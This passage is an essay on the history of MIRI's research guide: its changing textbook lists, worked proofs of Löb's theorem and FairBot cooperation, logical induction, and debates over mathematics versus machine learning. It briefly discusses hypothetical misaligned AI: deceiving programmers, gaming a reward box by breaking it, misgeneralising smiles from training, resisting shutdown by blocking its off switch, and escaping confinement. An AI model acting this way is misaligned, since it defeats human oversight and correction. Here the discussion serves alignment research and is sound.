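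The 2014 version also gave readers a reason to ignore this advice, because Soares wrote in it that perhaps the shortest path to a job at MIRI was to study the materials and then attend workshops. An anxious student who wanted the job might well have read everything. Years later, the researcher who had joined in 2015 was still warning that anyone who planned to spend two years learning all the mathematics before asking MIRI for a job should first discuss the plan with someone who worked there.

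### How machine learning came back

The 2014 guide initially had no AI textbook but included one within a few months. A reader who was trying to write a general AI in his spare time told Soares that the basic books should include *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He argued that real programs rely on simplifications, and that a theory of safe AI would be useless if those simplifications broke its assumptions. He also said that MIRI's work was of no use for what he was building, and that this should worry MIRI.

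Soares answered that research on Friendly AI was nowhere near the stage of writing a program, so knowing current methods was not yet required. But he agreed that it was useful and said he might add the book as an optional tool. The book was back on the list, near the bottom, before MIRI released the Sequences as a book in March 2015.

The 2015 revision changed the text more than the choice of books. Soares reordered the research topics, moving corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction, from first place to fifth. The guide also gained the example of the AI that builds smiling automata, which does not appear in the November 2014 version. The example illustrates a problem about training data, the kind of problem MIRI was supposedly teaching people to ignore around that time. The guide still offered only theoretical papers on that problem.

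After mid-2015, MIRI replaced Koller and Friedman's book with Judea Pearl's. The Goodreads copy of Soares's list, which dates from after that change, has 19 titles, and Russell and Norvig's is still the only general textbook on AI or machine learning. Later, after publishing its machine-learning agenda in 2016, MIRI added *All of Statistics*, by Larry Wasserman, and *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. A LessWrong commenter had praised *Understanding Machine Learning* in 2014, when it was new and MIRI was about to remove machine learning from the list.

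Soares's guide now says that fluency in statistics will help people contribute to the machine-learning agenda, and that knowing modern AI is important for putting MIRI's theoretical work in context. It also "highly" recommends an online course by Andrew Ng for practical familiarity with machine learning. Statistics, machine learning and AI are all under "The Basics", which covered four subjects in November 2014 and now covers seven. Russell and Norvig's textbook moved up from near the bottom.

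So readers saw very different lists depending on when they started. If leaving machine learning off a list taught people that it was not part of alignment, those who started in the winter of 2014–15 should have been more dismissive of it than those who started in 2013 or 2018. This comparison would be hard to make because there were few newcomers in any one year, and machine learning was improving quickly, which gave later readers other reasons to take it seriously.

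### The notes of 2016, 2019 and 2022

Soares said in 2014 that he intended to keep the website's version of the guide up to date, but after mid-2015 most of the new guidance came in notes. The first, from September 2016, almost two years after the guide appeared, says that the guide is based on the agent foundations agenda and refers readers to the machine-learning agenda for other promising directions. This corrected the impression that the guide covered everything MIRI thought worth doing.

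Apart from changes to the books already described, MIRI made only two sizable changes before 2019. It replaced Kenneth Rosen's discrete mathematics textbook with a free one by Lehman and colleagues, and it replaced the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when an individual can hope to do better than established institutions.

In March 2019 a MIRI employee acknowledged that the guide was missing a lot of new material and added a note at the top with different advice. It recommended that people with a background in computer science or software engineering apply to MIRI's workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, and said they needed no prior familiarity with MIRI's research. In 2014 would-be researchers had been told to start with the textbooks, but programmers could now apply without reading them. If the textbooks had been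 filtering out people who disliked proofs, they could no longer filter out engineers who followed the new advice.

For anyone who wanted to learn about the research itself, the note on Soares's guide recommended "Embedded Agency", MIRI's introduction to the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It also recommended a general guide to starting alignment research and a set of exercises by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher. Garrabrant advised people to take the introductory class in every branch of mathematics, because he had found the later classes much less helpful. He also suggested learning enough to understand all fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function must leave some input unchanged. MIRI no longer sent newcomers to the old list first, but it still expected those interested in agent foundations to learn a lot of mathematics.

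In its June 2022 note, MIRI did more to refer newcomers elsewhere. It was hiring less and was not running its workshops for computer scientists. The note recommended the same general guide to alignment research, an essay on how to become an independent researcher, and a collection of conversations that MIRI had held in late 2021. Anyone with further questions could post on LessWrong or write to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a separate organisation that experiments on machine-learning systems. This referral suggests that MIRI thought such experiments had some relevance to alignment, though it may simply have known that Shlegeris was willing to answer questions. The old list, beginning with set theory, remained below the notes.

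## What the textbooks taught, worked through

A recruit could take several routes through the guide. This section follows one that starts with set theory and computability, goes on to provability logic, and ends at a MIRI paper about programs that read each other's code before they play a game. The paper relies mainly on one theorem, which also explains why MIRI expected an AI to have trouble trusting an improved version of itself.

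### Programs that read programs

Set theory gives mathematicians a single language for numbers, functions and almost everything else they study. Students then learn from the computability textbook that a program is a piece of text, which they can turn into a number and feed to another program or back to the program itself.

This makes diagonalisation possible, a trick used repeatedly below. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can always tell whether another will stop. Alan Turing proved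 this in 1936, and it holds however fast the computer is.

Kurt Gödel had already used a similar trick on proofs. He constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement". If arithmetic is consistent, the statement has no proof, which makes it true.

### The utility theorem

Soares also put a result from economics among the basics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four things about its preferences:

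- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.

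The theorem is that any such agent acts as if it gave each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest average. If lottery A gives the outcomes probabilities pᵢ and lottery B gives them qᵢ, the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when

Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ)

Suppose an agent wants diamonds and is indifferent between one diamond for certain and an even chance of three or none. If we set u(none) = 0 and u(three) = 1, then u(one) must be 0.5. The agent will therefore choose one certain diamond over a 40% chance of three, because 0.4 is less than 0.5.

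The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of the agent's choices. This causes trouble for an AI that is supposed to serve several people. If it adds up their utilities, doubling one person's numbers doubles that person's influence, even though their preferences haven't changed. Soares lists this among the problems of value learning.

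The theorem lets a researcher reason about an agent without knowing how it was built. If the agent's preferences are consistent in these four ways, it has a utility function, and the researcher can ask what would maximise that function. But the theorem puts no limit on what the agent values, so a diamond-maximiser can satisfy it as well as a benevolent agent can. It also doesn't show that a real machine will have consistent preferences, or that anyone could find the utilities represented inside it. In 2014 Soares estimated a chance of about 15% that the framework would prove inadequate, partly because nobody yet knew whether an agent of this kind could be made to accept correction.

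### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since proofs are pieces of text and text can become numbers, PA can express claims about its own proofs. Write □P for "PA has a proof of P", and write PA ⊢ P when PA does prove P. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

If PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. The same holds for any stronger formal system and its own proofs.

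Most people find this strange, because "if P is provable, then P" looks harmless for any P. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the conjecture is false. If PA proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the conjecture itself, and so it would prove something false.

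The proof relies on a statement L that diagonalisation supplies, for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). It also needs three facts about provability. When PA proves something, it also proves that the thing is provable. PA proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, so is Y. And PA proves □X → □□X. Now assume that PA proves □P → P. It then proves each of these lines in turn:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
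|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Definition of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | Line 1 is provable, so a proof of L yields a proof of what follows from L |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 2, and the same fact about implications |
| 4 | □L → □□L | The third fact |
| 5 | □L → □P | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → P | Line 5 and the assumption |
| 7 | L | Line 6 is equivalent to L |
| 8 | □L | PA has just proved L |
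| 9 | P | Lines 6 and 8 |

When P is "0 = 1", the assumption becomes "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which amounts to PA being consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves that 0 = 1, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states.

### Two programs that cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

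| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own score by one point and lowers the other player's score by two. The usual conclusion is that rational players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Soares's readers reached the resulting paper after their textbook on provability logic. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, already found by earlier writers, that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. This is safe but fragile, since adding a comment to one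 copy's code makes the two defect. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but if the opponent is also simulating it, neither ever finishes.

The paper's alternative is FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, each seems to need a proof of the other's cooperation first, which suggests that both proof searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

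To find the answer, let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves the following:

1. □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does.
2. □B → A, for the same reason with the programs swapped.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of two things together gives a proof of each.
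5. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Line 5 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of P. Since PA proves line 6, each program finds the proof it was looking for, so both cooperate and each gets 2. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to MIRI's work on decision theory, was the first to prove this.

The derivation uses nothing about the programs except the rule in lines 1 and 2, so it still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. If each one instead defected exactly when it could prove that the other would defect, the same six lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would show that both defect.

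### Against programs that ignore their opponent

DefectBot defects whatever its opponent does, and PA can prove this from its code. If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot finds no such proof and defects, and both programs get 1. More generally, FairBot never gets 0 as long as everything PA proves is true, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

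PA cannot prove that FairBot defects here, although this is easy to see from outside. That would require proving that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would then be proving its own consistency. PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that FairBot defects.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. FairBot passes this test, but CooperateBot doesn't.

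| Opponent | FairBot's score, opponent's score | PrudentBot's score, opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Barasz and colleagues use a joke to answer the worry that taking advantage of CooperateBot may be unkind. The common cold, they say, "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put its host in hospital, yet few people feel they should infect their friends in return.

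The paper calls its set-up artificial, chiefly because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and says its theorems show that this kind of decision-making is possible, not that it is practical. Its main proofs also put no limit on the length of the search. Critch later proved a version for programs that only look at proofs up to k characters long. When k is too small, both programs defect, but above some threshold both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists that result as a 2019 article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the derivation of FairBot's cooperation again.

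This material connects to alignment through MIRI's research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system that makes bad decisions is not reliable, however good its goals are. The paper uses the example of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed while the agent considers changing its own, so it recommends defecting, even though the copy is certain to make the same move.

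Soares and Fallenstein then ask what should count as a copy. It might be the same algorithm written in another language, or a different algorithm that agrees 98% of the time. FairBot can handle the first case but not the second, because it acts only on proofs. Barasz and colleagues left probabilistic versions as an open problem.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Löb's theorem is good news for FairBot and bad news for an AI that wants to improve itself. Suppose an AI, the parent, is thinking of building a more capable successor. Both work from the same axioms, and both take an action only after proving that it is safe. The parent reads the successor's design and reasons like this:

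1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. So, for any action a that it takes, □Safe(a).
3. So a is safe.

The step from line 2 to line 3 needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a). By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to approve every action in advance, and a successor limited to actions its parent has already thought through is hardly more intelligent than the parent. Choosing axioms that prove □P → P for every P doesn't solve the problem, because by Löb's theorem such a system would prove everything, including contradictions.

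MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give the parent stronger axioms than the successor, so that the parent can prove that the successor's proofs are sound. But each successor must then be weaker than its parent, and the extra strength runs out after finitely many generations. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who also co-wrote the FairBot paper, found constructions in which each system trusts the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. These constructions have odd side effects, such as a system based on PA whose axioms imply that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

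Too much trust causes a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point might leave the job to its successor, trusting it to make sure the button gets pressed. If each successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. Soares told readers that a satisfactory solution would have to find the narrow range between too little trust and too much.

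The obstacle's relevance to real AI is much less certain than the theorem. Nobody expected an advanced AI to do all its reasoning by formal proof. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the problem might look like an accident of using formal logic, but replied that early attempts to combine logic with probability had met many of the same difficulties. However, Stuart Armstrong, whose work on correctable AI is also in the guide, had noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits him with this point, but adds that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. It sketches some results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. A student who spent months on the proof-based version in 2015 was therefore learning a real theorem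 about a model that might have little to do with the AI people would build.

### The 87,653rd digit of π

Someone who has not worked out the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably say that the chance of it being a 7 is about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, and so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By a basic law of probability, when X implies Y, Y must be at least as probable as X. A perfectly consistent reasoner is therefore as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the opposite claim shows that the probability of a 7 must be zero.

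Researchers call the missing kind of doubt *logical uncertainty*. An AI predicting what a program will do is logically uncertain even if it has all the code. Doubt about a coin tossed out of sight is different, because no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Soares wrote in the guide that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), MIRI's best-known progress on the problem, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which shows traders what some shares are worth. The prices have to meet one condition, roughly that no trader ever makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited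 amount and using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

For example, suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for one large n after another. If 7s keep turning up about a tenth of the time, a trader who buys a share in each claim gets back 10 cents a share on average, and so keeps making 5 cents a share. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling. So, assuming nobody has a quick way to predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents long before anyone calculates them.

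The paper gives an algorithm that meets the condition. For any one trader, there are always prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" as the days pass, and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a good reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them (a computer can run it, and traders cannot exploit it) and then proved that ten more follow. They also showed that no algorithm could have all 17.

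One of the ten is a kind of self-trust. Very roughly, if P_now is the reasoner's present probability and P_later a future one, then

P_now(X, given that P_later(X) is above p) is at least about p.

So a reasoner that learns it will later be 95% sure of something becomes about that sure now. Löb's theorem rules out a comparable attitude in a system that relies on proof. The paper's reasoner can also handle statements about itself, such as one that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 80% on a certain day. Over a long series of such statements, the probabilities get so close to 80% that no trader can efficiently predict which side they will fall on.

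Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about, and most of its guarantees hold only in the very long run. Theorists still think highly of it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty.

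### What the exercises leave out

None of these exercises involves a trained system. Someone writes FairBot's rule in a few lines, and a student can read it and prove what FairBot will do. A neural network has no such rule to read. Gradient descent sets its weights by gradually reducing its error on training data, which backpropagation makes possible. A student could work through the whole path from set theory to PrudentBot without meeting the question of generalisation, which is how a network will behave on inputs unlike any in its training data.

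The revised guide was less narrow, since its example of the smiling automata is about generalisation. *Logical Induction* presents a theory of learning and notes how much it resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. But its algorithm learns which mathematical statements to believe, and it doesn't use a neural network or gradient descent.

One interpretation is that practice on these exercises may have taught something the textbooks do not state, that a real problem is one that would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. A faster computer does not help with Turing's program H. FairBot can search every proof there is, and the parent AI cannot get past Löb's theorem by computing for longer. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to identify an agent's best action "even given unlimited computing power", and MIRI had its own reasons for posing problems in this form. A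 student who had spent a year on them could easily start to see collecting better data or running more tests as engineering for other people to do.

The test also sorts problems in an unexpected way. Logical uncertainty about a digit of π fails it, since a reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit. The problem of the smiling automata passes, because a learner could examine every possible rule that fits its training labels and still be unable to tell from them which one people had in mind. A student who applied the test consistently would have had to count that problem, which is about training data, as a real one.

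## Why MIRI held that the problem was mathematics before it was machine learning

MIRI's researchers posed problems that assumed unlimited computing power because they thought nobody could build a safe AI, or check that one was safe, until somebody had worked out precisely what "safe" meant. They considered that a job for mathematics. They made this case several times between 2013 and 2018, and people who knew machine learning disputed it from the start, sometimes in person.

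### From philosophy to mathematics

Helm wrote in his 2013 course list that he had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem. He had since decided that it was "mostly a math problem", because most of the theory of self-reference, decision-making and general AI had not yet been formalized. In the comments, Muehlhauser added that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that somebody had to turn them into mathematics, probably by inventing new mathematics, before anyone could solve them. He said this was why MIRI was not looking for great programmers at that stage. *Logical Induction* later turned one such philosophical problem, doubt about unproved statements, into mathematics and proved theorems about it.

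Some of Helm's readers had doubts. One wished that MIRI would stop talking about "new fundamental math", since existing mathematics seemed able to express most problems and the subject was too confused for anyone to know what mathematics it needed. Another wanted researchers to study what human values are and how the brain produces them, and expected a rough account from psychologists and neuroscientists to guide the formal work. Someone else recommended cryptography as the nearest thing to provable Friendliness, because students could see how far "provable security" had come after thousands of mathematician-years.

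### Why testing would not be enough

*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) describes extensive testing as essential but not sufficient. In its example, from 2002, Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design did not use the capacitors that human designers rely on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation without radio waves would not have shown that the circuit might fail with no computer nearby.

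Soares and Fallenstein used the same circuit to explain why they wanted a formal understanding as well as tests. Researchers need to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and why that system should solve it. They can't explain why a system works until it exists, but they can start defining the problem at once. Soares and Fallenstein granted that practice had often come before theory, but they thought that order was too dangerous where mistakes could cost lives.

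### What a giant computer could not do

To choose which problems to work on first, MIRI's researchers asked what they would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". They kept the problems that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. For example, an automated engineer with poor computer vision could still help to improve it, but it would be foolish to ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design AIs that accept correction.

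*MIRI's Approach* illustrates the difference between hard and easy problems with an indestructible box. The box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a known method would do very well at this. It treats every computer program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, and throws out any that disagree with what the box has done so far. In the standard version, a surviving program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler guesses count for more. The method then chooses the plan a with the highest value of

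Σ 2⁻ⁿ × (the score that the program predicts for a)

Suppose two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight. If it predicts 5 points for plan A and none for plan B, while the longer predicts none for A and 10 for B, the plans' relative values are 4 × 5 = 20 for A and 1 × 10 = 10 for B, so the method chooses A. Marcus Hutter devised the general form of this method, AIXI.

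The method uses only the programs' predicted scores, not their internals. If the box were breakable, the best plan would very likely be to break it open and make it give the highest score forever. The diamond problem is harder because diamonds don't come with a score. The AI has to identify them within its own model of the world, and nobody knew how to program that step.

MIRI's researchers therefore divided AI's open problems into those people could already solve in principle and those nobody could yet solve even in principle. They put deep learning in the first group, as a powerful way of doing in practice what a giant computer could do by brute force. A footnote in the essay calls problems in this group important for making AI more capable but "lower-priority" for aligning it.

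That footnote is about machine learning as a way of making AI more capable, and doesn't discuss experiments on whether a trained system is safe, though it comes close to saying that machine learning was a subject for other people. Elsewhere the essay says that many researchers were working on tools for seeing inside neural networks, and treats the opacity of those networks as a real danger.

### Poe, Shannon and the chess program

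MIRI's favourite precedent was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play chess, was a hoax. But he mistakenly believed that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from another.

In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess. The program follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and scores the final positions. It then works backwards, picking the best move on its own turns and assuming the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program.

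No real computer could finish this calculation, and by MIRI's count Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, took another 46 years. Deep Blue didn't search the full tree of moves either, but Shannon's method had given programmers a clear idea of what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

In November 2014, in the comments under the LessWrong copy of the research guide, Soares said that MIRI was trying to do for Friendly AI what Shannon had done for chess. Until somebody managed it, he said, "friendliness" was "just this amorphous blob with good affect attached". A reader of MIRI's research agenda objected that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive working AI is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reply was that having a computer makes it much easier to write a practical chess program, but Shannon's theory was still a great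 help.

Chess shows that an idealised solution can come first and be useful, but it is only one favourable case. *MIRI's Approach* admits that its way of choosing problems was the controversial part. The essay also concedes that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, though they would have found it harder to see when their methods would fail.

### Rockets

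*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, another MIRI essay, compares building safe AI to landing on the Moon. Engineers have to reach escape velocity safely, somebody has to choose a landing site, and somebody has to work out how to get there. The essay calls this last task "rocket alignment" and uses it to illustrate MIRI's research.

Yudkowsky also used rockets to make a point about stress. *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*, a question-and-answer page, quotes a talk in which he warned that an algorithm that works well enough to make a robot stagger across a room may still break when it runs at a smarter-than-human level. In 2018 he wrote *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, an imaginary conversation in a world where people build rockets but don't understand orbits. A researcher there studies how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the planet, and has to explain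 why this matters when nobody plans to travel by cannonball.

The Moon comparison separates safe engineering from getting to the right place, which could have given readers a narrow idea of alignment. An experiment to find out whether a trained system has learned the intended goal is about getting to the right place, so it fits the essay's own description of alignment. But a reader might have counted all experiments on trained systems, including this one, as engineering.

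### The argument over the missing textbook

The programmer who wanted Russell and Norvig's AI textbook in the 2014 guide took one of his arguments from the book. To find a route, a computer can search only forwards from the start, or it can also search backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. If there are b choices at each step and the goal is k steps away, a one-way search examines about bᵏ possibilities and a two-way search about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten choices at each step and six steps, that is a million possibilities compared with two thousand. He thought that MIRI should likewise study practical designs alongside the theory and let each guide the other. Soares replied that MIRI was not yet looking for a design, because it was still trying to define the target.

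The programmer also thought that dangerous AI could be only 5 to 20 years away, and he wanted MIRI to study how to confine an AI so that it could not affect the world. Soares doubted that this was possible, because any processor affects its surroundings, as the accidental radio had shown, and an AI that talks to people can act through them. Soares's 95% range for the arrival of general AI was 5 to 150 years, with an average of about 50, but he agreed that the research should be on a 20-to-30-year schedule.

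Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong contributor, had some sympathy with both sides. He pointed out that Shannon had at least known the rules of chess. If Shannon had looked for a method of winning any game at all, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. Sotala warned that MIRI might spend years defining friendliness in terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, only for practical AI research to show that the theory was the wrong framework and find a better one. MIRI would then have wasted its time even if it cared only about ideal solutions.

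Soares agreed that researchers needed to understand computation and logic. But he thought AI textbooks mostly contained tricks for getting good behaviour out of narrow systems. To him, these tricks were more like the programming techniques of 1950, which Shannon had not needed, than like the rules of chess. This only partly answers Sotala, since nobody in 2014 could be sure which discoveries in practical AI would turn out to be tricks and which rules.

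Other readers argued over whether the ideal case is easier. One said it was, and that researchers could adapt the solution to the real world afterwards. Another replied that real constraints often make a problem easier. Finding the shortest route through many cities is very hard in general, but a particular map may have a symmetry that makes it manageable. He also recalled a fellow student who drew up axioms for an idealised physical theory and proved many useful things about it, until his adviser showed him that only a trivial theory satisfied the axioms.

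Soares ended with a much weaker claim than the one his critics had attacked. He said that MIRI's approach was fairly promising but not the only one. He named Stuart Russell and Nick Hay as people working on approaches that would make more use of modern AI, and said that they and MIRI occasionally met to talk.

This, together with Soares's statement that he would not discourage other directions, is strong evidence that he did not write the guide to define the subject in a way that excluded machine learning. A reader suggested putting the clarification in the guide itself, where more newcomers would see it, but MIRI did not add its note on other directions until September 2016.

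### Proof or statistics

MIRI had already had a version of this argument in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who called the meeting; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The five spent part of the day discussing whom MIRI should recruit, and much of the rest discussing how early in the design process safety has to be considered and what could show that a design was safe. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, has the transcript on its website.

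Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished AI. He thought designers who began with a safe overall structure could still use whatever worked in many places inside it, but those who began with whatever worked probably couldn't impose a safe structure afterwards. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did beforehand, the later in the process they could add safety.

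Amodei asked about a vision system that learned by statistical methods and whose inner workings nobody could understand. Yudkowsky was willing to put one in a Friendly AI, as long as its algorithm was well understood and it only reported what it saw. He was also "basically fine" with existing systems that learned how to act, if nobody used them to decide how an AI should rewrite itself. He would be much more worried if the same algorithms ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

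Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them within their stated terms. If 1,000 draws from a barrel have gone well, someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely should put the chance that the next draw from the same barrel fails at 1 in 1,002. But an AI that becomes superintelligent will be in situations that its testers never tried, which is like drawing from a different barrel, so the guarantee no longer applies.

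His example resembled the guide's smiling automata. The AI can at first get smiles only by making people happy, and it passes 10,000 tests before it becomes able to make smiles directly. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a crude grasp of happiness would be too badly built to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal because they had inferred it only from its past behaviour.

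Yudkowsky believed that evidence corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. An AI that thinks things fall upwards soon gets evidence that they don't. If a fault changes a tenth of its goals, it gets no evidence that anything is wrong, even with the other nine-tenths intact. Steinhardt thought this difference would shrink if the AI had a sound rule for learning what to value, since its goals would then depend on its beliefs. He said people would have good reasons to develop such a rule well before AI surpassed humans. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years.

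Steinhardt then described programs that infer what a driver wants from how they drive. Yudkowsky asked whether the programs had learned on their own what a slippery road was. They hadn't, because the programmers had classified the roads in advance.

Amodei summed up the dispute as a choice between pursuing formal guarantees harder and thinking in more statistical terms. Yudkowsky didn't quite accept the first position as a description of his own. He wanted proofs about how the AI reasons and changes itself, but he said first-order logic was a poor fit for the outside world and expected the AI's reasoning about it to be probabilistic. A student who knew MIRI mainly through its logic textbooks could easily have missed this.

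He also claimed less for Löb's theorem than its place in the guide suggests. He said the Löbian obstacle might never come up in a real AI, and he valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. This surprised Steinhardt, who had thought MIRI saw it as something it had to overcome. He was much more interested in how an AI could learn what to value. Yudkowsky could not state any problem of that kind as neatly. So newcomers studied Löb's theorem partly because it made a good exercise, which the guide did not explain.

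Even when the two sides picked a problem together, they struggled to agree on what the problem was. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that rewrites itself but has no reason to remove its own off switch. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky thought this left out the difficulty, which is that an AI with the goal of building the tallest possible stack of red blocks will put its hand in the way when someone reaches for the button, because it can't add to the stack once it is off. Steinhardt accepted that this was a real problem but thought researchers would have to solve several others first.

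Amodei eventually decided that the "linchpin" was transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing internally. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason, but he didn't expect that to happen. In his experience, AI researchers first found algorithms that worked, then tried to interpret them, and used them anyway if interpretation was too hard. There was still a clear way for machine-learning research to change his mind, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such research was irrelevant to the problem.

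Karnofsky thought the philosophical problems were real but that people should tackle them later, in a laboratory where they could experiment on an actual AI. Yudkowsky distrusted anyone who planned to rely on makeshift solutions before knowing what an ideal solution looked like.

### What outside reviewers thought

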